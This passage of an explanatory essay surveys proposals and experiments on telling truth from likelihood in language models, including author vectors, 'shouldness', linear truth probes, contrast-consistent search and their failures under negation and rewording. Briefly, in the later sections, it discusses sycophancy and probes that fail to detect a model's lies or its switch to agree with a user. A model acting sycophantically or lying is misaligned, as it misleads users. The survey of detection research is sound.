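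### Three functions in one model

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Dream, Truth, & Good* (2025) that developers should build the distinction into training. Pretraining creates what Demski calls a dream machine, which can extrapolate any kind of text, true or false. Post-training tries to turn the same model into a truth machine, which gets facts right, and a good machine, which is helpful, honest and harmless. Because developers train one model for all three functions without separating them, improving one can damage another.

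Demski's main example is fiction, where Claude tends to slip into its usual assistant voice. Karouzos and colleagues measured a loss of variety during post-training, which supports this part of the argument. Demski expects similar trouble from mixing truth with goodness but offers no evidence for it. Sycophancy is a plausible case, though, because training a model to please people can make it abandon a correct answer.

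The proposed remedy begins in pretraining. Alongside each text, the model would receive or infer an author vector, a list of numbers that represents who wrote it, and similar information about the date. Developers could then choose whose writing the model should continue by setting the vector directly, instead of hinting at it in a prompt. The other two functions would be additional authors:

1. The truth-telling author would know as much as possible. Its training would also include questions about how every other author would write, so that it could draw on everything the model has learned about them.
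2. The good author would use the truth-telling author's knowledge to work out what is good, and most users would talk to this one.

The father could then get three separate answers about television. An imitation of other parents would give the figure they tend to write, the truth-telling author would give the actual average, and the good author would give advice. Training the new authors should not remove the model's ability to imitate the old ones.

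The idea resembles Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis that models already infer what type of author is writing, but Demski would make the inference explicit and adjustable. Nobody has shown that the vectors would separate knowledge from style or values. A commenter on the post pointed out that the same person writes differently in academic papers, on a blog and on Twitter, so a single vector per author may be too crude. Demski tentatively suggested letting the date and other details account for such differences.

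### The author who knows too much

Another commenter objected that imitating a very knowledgeable author would produce more invented answers. Suppose a user asks an all-knowing oracle, "How many fingers am I holding behind my back?" The oracle would know, so a model predicting its reply will give a number, such as three, rather than "I can't see your hand," even though the model has no information about the hand. The commenter concluded that the model should imitate an author who knows exactly what the model knows.

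This is a strong objection to simply turning up a "knowledgeable" setting, which is how Demski first explains the truth-telling author, but it has less force against another part of the proposal. Demski also describes the author as a real one, the AI system itself, whose training would provide examples of what it writes. If those examples include "I don't know" wherever the system lacks the information, the best prediction of its reply in those cases is also "I don't know." The proposal therefore depends on training that rewards such admissions, much like the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues recommend, and not just on calling the author knowledgeable.

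### Probability and "shouldness"

A further reply to *Dream, Truth, & Good* suggests keeping two numbers for every text. One is its probability. The commenter calls the other "shouldness" and defines it as the probability multiplied by the expected utility, which is how good the outcome would be on average. Dividing the two numbers therefore recovers the utility:

expected utility = shouldness / probability

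The idea comes from Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory. We can illustrate it by assigning invented values to two messages the neighbour might write in a card to a woman whose mother has died.

| Message | Probability | Shouldness | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry for your loss" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| A line about her mother's terrible driving | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Either of the two | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.08 |

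The stock phrase is fifty times more probable than the line about driving and has ten times the shouldness, but only a fifth of the utility. Shouldness is convenient because its values for separate possibilities add up, as probabilities do, which the last row shows. Dividing a group's total shouldness by its total probability gives the group's average utility.

The commenter suggests that two language models could learn the two measures. Subtracting one model's log-probability from the other's would then give the logarithm of the utility. DPO's implicit reward is also a log-ratio between two models, although the second model comes from an earlier stage of training. A language model's probabilities must be positive and add up to 1, so developers would have to choose a scale on which no text has a negative utility and the average utility is 1.

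### What preferences would have to supply

The probability model could learn from ordinary text, as base models do now. That text isn't enough to train the shouldness model, because it reflects how often people write each message but not how good the message is. In principle, developers could weight each message in the text by its utility, so that each appearance of the line about driving counts five times as much as an appearance of the stock phrase. But someone would first have to supply those utilities, and the obvious source is people's preferences.

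The usual preference data wouldn't be enough. If the daughter says she prefers the line about driving, we know its utility is higher, but not that it is five times as high. To find that out, we could offer her a gamble. Suppose a card with a cruel joke has a utility of zero. If she is indifferent between getting the stock phrase for certain and a gamble that gives her the line about driving one time in five and the cruel joke otherwise, then the line about driving has five times the utility of the stock phrase. Raters don't usually answer such questions. Developers can estimate the strength of a preference from how often raters disagree, but this requires a further assumption about how people choose.

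The utilities would also need a common scale across prompts. Raters normally compare two replies to the same prompt, which doesn't show whether a good condolence message is worth more than a good recipe. The model would also have to extend these utilities to texts that no rater has seen. The commenter suggests alternating preference training with pretraining so that the two models develop different internal mechanisms from early on, but no experiment has tested this.

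Small errors could be serious because the method divides one tiny number by another. If the shouldness model overestimates the probability of every token by 5% relative to the probability model, a 100-token message will seem about 130 times better than it is. Developers who searched for the highest utility would then tend to find strange, improbable texts that the two models had misjudged. The commenter proposes preventing this by keeping the system close to a base model. But the line about the mother's driving is also improbable under a base model, so a strong enough constraint would suppress that line along with the nonsense.

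## Can probes inside a model separate truth from likelihood?

Endorsing a statement here means judging it true. The generator and validator scores both come from a model's probabilities. A probe reads the model's activations instead, but its output can still depend on likelihood, because the activations serve to predict the next token and so carry plenty of information about which text is probable. Researchers have good evidence that probes can detect something other than likelihood in simple statements. It is much less certain that this something is truth, or that one probe can detect it in every kind of text.

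### How a probe finds a direction

A model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 entries. To train a truth probe, researchers run the model on hundreds of statements that they have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." For each one, they save the activations at a chosen layer, usually for the final full stop, because earlier tokens can't reflect the words that follow them. A linear probe then computes

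p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations for the statement, μ is the average list over all the training statements, and w is a list of weights. The dot means that the probe multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If the lists had only two entries, with w = (2, −1) and h − μ = (1.5, 0.5), the sum would be 2.5 and the probability 92%. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w until the probe gives high probabilities to the true statements and low ones to the false statements.

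The vector w gives a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. They can also find one without optimisation, by subtracting the average activation for the false statements from the average activation for the true ones.

Many studies score a probe by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

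### Statements with the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) was an early attempt to detect truth this way. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals and inventions, and trained a small neural network on the activations of Meta's OPT-6.7B for statements on five of the topics. The network then classified statements on the sixth as true or false with fairly good accuracy.

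Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method for a larger model, LLaMA 30B. Their probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the topic and layer. The researchers then negated some of the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On scientific facts, accuracy fell from about 82% to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original versions of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts still reached only 53% to 60%.

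The probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in plain statements but not in negated ones. Likelihood is an obvious candidate.

### Where truth and likelihood come apart

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested this candidate. They wrote simple statements that the Llama 2 models could almost certainly judge as true or false, and measured the correlation between the statements' truth and the log-likelihood that the 70-billion-parameter model gave them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and a negative correlation would mean that true statements tend to be less likely than false ones.

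| Type of statement | Correlation between truth and log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 0.85 |
| A city is not in a country | −0.63 |
| A Spanish word means an English word | 0.95 |
| A Spanish word does not mean an English word | −0.89 |

In one example of the reversal, the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", although "France" makes the statement false. A probe that detected only likelihood would do well on the first and third types and badly on the other two.

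Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on the plain and negated city statements together. Likelihood is a poor guide to truth in this mixture, because likely statements tend to be true in one half and false in the other. These probes transferred better than probes trained on plain statements alone, mainly because they did better on the negated Spanish statements. Those statements cover a topic the probes weren't trained on, and the true ones are usually unlikely, so tracking likelihood can't explain the improvement.

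The researchers also built a control set of 10,000 pieces of text that made no factual claim. Each ended with either LLaMA 13B's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. A probe trained on this set therefore detects likelihood. It accurately classified the plain Spanish statements as true or false, but it did worse than chance on sets where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones. So likelihood can also be read from the activations, but along a direction that classifies statements differently from a truth probe.

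Probes trained on number comparisons, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-four, classified more than 95% of the plain Spanish statements correctly in the two larger models. The probes must therefore have learned something that isn't specific to numbers, but it could still be likelihood, since truth and likelihood nearly coincide in that test set.

The results also depended on model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the number comparisons grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". Only the 70-billion-parameter model separated true from false statements along the same direction for both types of comparison.

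### Changing a model's answer

A direction can predict truth even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model used the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark altered its activations as it processed a prompt. The prompt contained some statements about Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and ended with one for the model to label. The researchers added the truth direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one. They chose the size of the shift so that adding it would give the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one.

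In the table below, a score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model labelled the altered statement as confidently as it normally labels a statement of the opposite kind. Each direction is a difference between averages.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated city statements | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
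| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The directions from the city statements had a large effect on labels for Spanish words, so the model's answers depend on something close to them. A direction found by training a linear probe on the same statements had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52 in the 13-billion-parameter model, although it classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as the other directions did. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe has found what the model uses.

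The bottom row complicates this result, because intervening along a direction for likelihood also changed many answers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and likelihood have a 0.95 correlation in the plain Spanish statements, the only ones they used for this experiment. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the interventions don't separate truth from likelihood nearly as well as the negated datasets do. Repeating the interventions on the negated Spanish statements would be more informative.

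### Layers and instructions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes have trouble with "not" by identifying two directions in the model's activations. One separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. The other also separates them, but it reverses when the statements are negated, so a probe trained only on statements without negation may pick up a mixture of the two. Their classifier, which accounts for this, correctly classified 94% of simple statements and detected 95% of more complex lies.

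Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between these directions changes from layer to layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on statements of that kind from layer 4. But from layers 4 to 10, its AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it nearly always scored false ones above true ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. The general direction then became the larger of the two, and in the middle layers the probe also worked on negated statements.

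This may explain some earlier failures, but not all, since Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of their model. They also used an older model and a different kind of probe.

The direction changes with the prompt too. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the direction they found with the question was almost at right angles to the one without it, and at some layers probes trained without the question did much worse on the new activations. They also cite Schouten and colleagues (2025), who found that adding a premise before a statement changed how a probe classified it. Some sensitivity to the prompt is appropriate, because a premise can be evidence, but the added question gives no evidence about whether the statement is true. A researcher who wants to reuse a probe has to know which prompts it works with.

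Other results in the same study are more favourable to the general direction. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an average AUC of 0.96 on city facts, and with the added question it reached 1. Counting was much harder, as in the statement that exactly two cities in a list of five are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained useful information that the first probe missed. Longer lists also make longer statements, which could account for part of the difference. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had found a similar pattern, which Poulis and colleagues summarise as strong transfer across simple logical changes and weaker transfer to broad question sets.

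### Finding a direction without labels

All these probes need correct labels, which nobody can supply for questions that people can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies instead on the fact that one answer to a yes–no question must be true and the other false. CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and doesn't need a label for which one is true.

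Since the two texts end in different words, CCS first subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No". This is meant to stop the probe from just detecting the last word. It then looks for a probe with the lowest average value of

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

where p(yes) is the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" text being true, and p(no) is the same for the "No" text. The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the second term rewards it for being decisive. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of only 0.0001.

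The loss doesn't use correct answers. It also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways round and kept the better result. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Choosing the likelier of the two answers, after correcting for any general bias towards one of them, was right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained on labels was right 83.7% of the time.

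A prompt that opened with wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, as the model imitated the errors. CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8% with this prompt and 82.1% without the wrong answers. A probe can therefore sometimes recover right answers when the prompt has made wrong ones likely.

### What else is consistent

But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can satisfy this loss perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, instead of truth. Suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the question has an even number of words, and the reverse otherwise. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express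 it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

They first had probes classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, every unsupervised method's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

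In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and attributed a random opinion to her. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. The probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer.

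A third experiment is harder to explain by word matching, because the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the text in question. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice identified topics correctly except when the topic was a company, where she gave a wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, followed this rule on new texts about companies. Two other unsupervised methods mostly still gave the correct topic.

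Probes trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the right information was still in the activations. The unsupervised methods picked out whatever was most prominent, as did those of Canavan and colleagues in 2026. Levinstein and Herrmann had similar trouble with simple statements and their negations. Their CCS probes had low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. In two of the three layers they tested, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation, even after the subtraction that should have hidden it.

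### Probing compared with asking

If a probe gives better answers than the model does, that doesn't necessarily mean the model holds the truth but states something else. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Kevin Liu and colleagues, examined disagreements between probes and model answers in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Asking GPT-2 XL | Probing GPT-2 XL | Asking GPT-J | Probing GPT-J |
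|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes–no questions from web searches | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Science exam questions | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| True and false factual claims | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 90% and the probe gives the right one 55%. The probe does better because it avoids the model's overconfidence on a question where the activations contain little useful information. This is hardly evidence that the model internally represented the right answer as true. Cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right were rare, except among the factual claims, where the probes also made many errors.

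The comparison was also uneven, because the probe had learned from labelled examples and the model had not. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL itself on correct answers. Asking the trained model was more accurate than probing the original by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 on factual claims, but the probe was still 1.7 points more accurate on the web questions.

Each method contained some information the other lacked. Taking a weighted average of their probabilities raised GPT-J's accuracy on science questions to 90.5%. Liu and colleagues think it more likely that the probe and the model's answers draw on partly different processes inside the model. If the answers only concealed a belief that the probe revealed, the gain from combining them would be surprising. Both models are small and old, so the proportions may be quite different in current models.

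### Unfamiliar wording

A probe can detect something other than likelihood and still only work on likely text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested for this by altering statements while trying to preserve their meaning. They added one to five random typos, inserted stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and swapped the labels accordingly. For each altered set, they measured the average perplexity and trained new probes on the altered statements, so poor results can't come from a probe trained on the original statements failing to transfer.

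On Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUC of at least 0.96 under three methods: a small neural network, a linear probe, and asking the model whether the statement was correct. The AUC, which measures how well a method separates true from false statements, fell as the changes raised perplexity. The researchers fitted a straight line to the results for each of ten models and reported its slope. A more negative slope means a larger drop in AUC for the same rise in perplexity.

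| Model | Neural-network probe | Linear probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B (base) | −1.45 | −0.79 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B (assistant) | −1.37 | −0.84 | −0.54 |
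| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 |

Almost every slope is negative, but their sizes are hard to compare. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but some are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with one predictor, so the unit is unclear. A slope also depends on how far perplexity rises. If the same typos raise one model's perplexity much less than another's, the first model will have a steeper slope even if both lose the same amount of AUC. This could partly explain why the largest Llama looks the most fragile, even though Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better in larger models.

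### Did the changes destroy information?

True and false statements may have become harder to separate because the changes removed the difference between them. One of the simple statements is that scandium has atomic number 21. If a typo turns 21 into 27, the statement becomes false but keeps its label of "true", so a probe that classifies it as false is marked wrong. Haller and colleagues don't report having people check that the altered statements kept their meaning.

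This objection is strong for typos but weaker for some of the other changes. Stray punctuation leaves every letter in place, so a patient reader could work out the original. Putting a sentence in Yoda's word order also generally keeps its meaning, yet the AUC still fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity, as it did with typos. So lost information is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

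But perplexity can't be the whole explanation either, because translation reduced the AUC without measurably raising perplexity. The cause might be translation errors, or the model might represent facts less clearly in French and Spanish. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the probes' AUC, which suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had trouble with negation because of what they had learned, not because the activations lacked the information.

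Comparisons between subjects also complicate the link with familiarity. Llama 3.1 8B had an average perplexity of 19.3 on electrical engineering questions and 6.3 on high-school US history. Yet the slope was much steeper for history (−1.80) than for engineering (−0.20). The history questions were about twelve times as long, which may have made them more fragile.

Haller and colleagues also looked separately at questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. The AUC started higher for these but fell about as steeply. This rules out the possibility that the drop occurs only where the model's knowledge is weak. It doesn't show whether altering the statements removed information needed to judge them, because the model had answered the unaltered questions. Asking people to judge the altered statements would test this. If people judged them nearly as well as the originals while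 the probes did much worse, the problem would be in the model's representations.

Even that result wouldn't show that the probes were measuring likelihood. Likelihood could determine how well a truth probe works without determining whether it classifies a particular statement as true, just as a bathroom scale that only works on a hard floor still measures weight, not the hardness of the floor.

### One direction or several

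*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model contains some truth directions that work across many kinds of statement and others that work for only one. This could explain both the successes and the failures. A probe trained on one kind of statement may pick up a mix of the two types of direction, so its failure on other kinds doesn't prove that no general direction exists.

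Probes for Llama 3.3 70B that were each trained on one of five types of statement also worked well on the other four. The types were definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical behaviour. This is broader transfer than most earlier work had found, and it extends to statements that are true only within a story, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring.

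The same probes did little better than guessing in two tests of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55. In one, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked for a dishonest person's statements about the world, and the researchers counted a true statement as the lie because the user expected a false one. A probe that detected literal truth should have ranked the statements in the second test backwards, with an AUC near 0, but these probes seem to have no longer detected truth at all.

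Training one probe on all the data gave high scores on every test. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general truth direction. Junteng Liu and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, had also found that probes transferred much better after training on more than 40 datasets. But to succeed on the dishonest-person test, a probe has to classify true statements as lies on that test and as honest on the others. The combined probe therefore seems to detect something closer to honesty towards the user than to truth. It was also trained on examples from every test, so it might still miss a new kind of lie.

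The study also casts doubt on an argument against general directions, that two probes are often nearly at right angles to each other. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, and the other directions add noise to the comparison. When Ying and colleagues gave more weight to the directions in which activations vary most, their measure explained 98% of the differences in how well probes transferred, versus 56% for the ordinary angle. Near-right angles like those Poulis and colleagues measured may therefore exaggerate how different two probes are.

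Post-training seems to make models represent sycophantic answers less like other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues' probes, trained on factual and similar statements, detected sycophantic answers with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the assistant versions, the AUC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Pandey found that the signal for a user's mistake survived post-training. The two findings are compatible because Ying and colleagues probed the model's own answers instead of its reaction to the user's claim.

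### Belief, truth or common opinion

The experiments with negated statements count strongly against the idea that a probe reads only likelihood, but they don't separate truth from common opinion. Nearly everyone with a view on whether Paris is in France is right, and Marks and Tegmark say that for this reason their statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann argue that training with labels always has this problem, because researchers can only label statements confidently when the answer is beyond serious dispute. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would get the same score on such data as a probe for truth. CCS has the same problem, since the chance that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the chance that it isn't, also equals 1.

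Popular misconceptions are a better test. Haller and colleagues used the TruthfulQA questions, among others, and their neural-network probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.75 on the unaltered answers. The activations therefore contain some information that separates true answers from myths. But this probe was trained on labelled myths, so it may have exploited quirks of the test. A stricter test would train the probe only on uncontroversial statements and then try it on misconceptions.

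An accurate probe also doesn't necessarily show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his opinions. Similarly, a probe learns to combine whatever information helps it match the researchers' labels. If the model has learned a falsehood, training on those labels pushes the probe to contradict the model.

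The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent something, such as truth. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the model must use the pattern, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only about the first condition.

The evidence is mixed on whether models use truth directions. Marks and Tegmark's shifts made a model relabel statements as true or false. Ying and colleagues measured how much more probable a correct answer was than an incorrect one, using 1,024 factual questions and Llama 3.1 8B. Directions for particular kinds of statement increased this gap by an average of 0.05 in log-probability, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.05. The general direction reduced the gap by 0.07. The first experiment resembles a validator score and the second a generator score, so a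 model might rely on a truth direction when checking a statement but make little use of it when producing an answer.

Testing the condition that the pattern can be wrong requires a model with a known false belief. Researchers could create one by training a model on a false claim about the age of a bridge, much as Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts. They could then check whether a probe trained on other subjects rated the claim true, as a probe for belief should. Training would also make the claim more likely, so they would need to test its negation too. If the model had learned that the bridge was medieval, "The bridge is not medieval" could still be fairly likely text, but a probe for the model's belief should rate it false.
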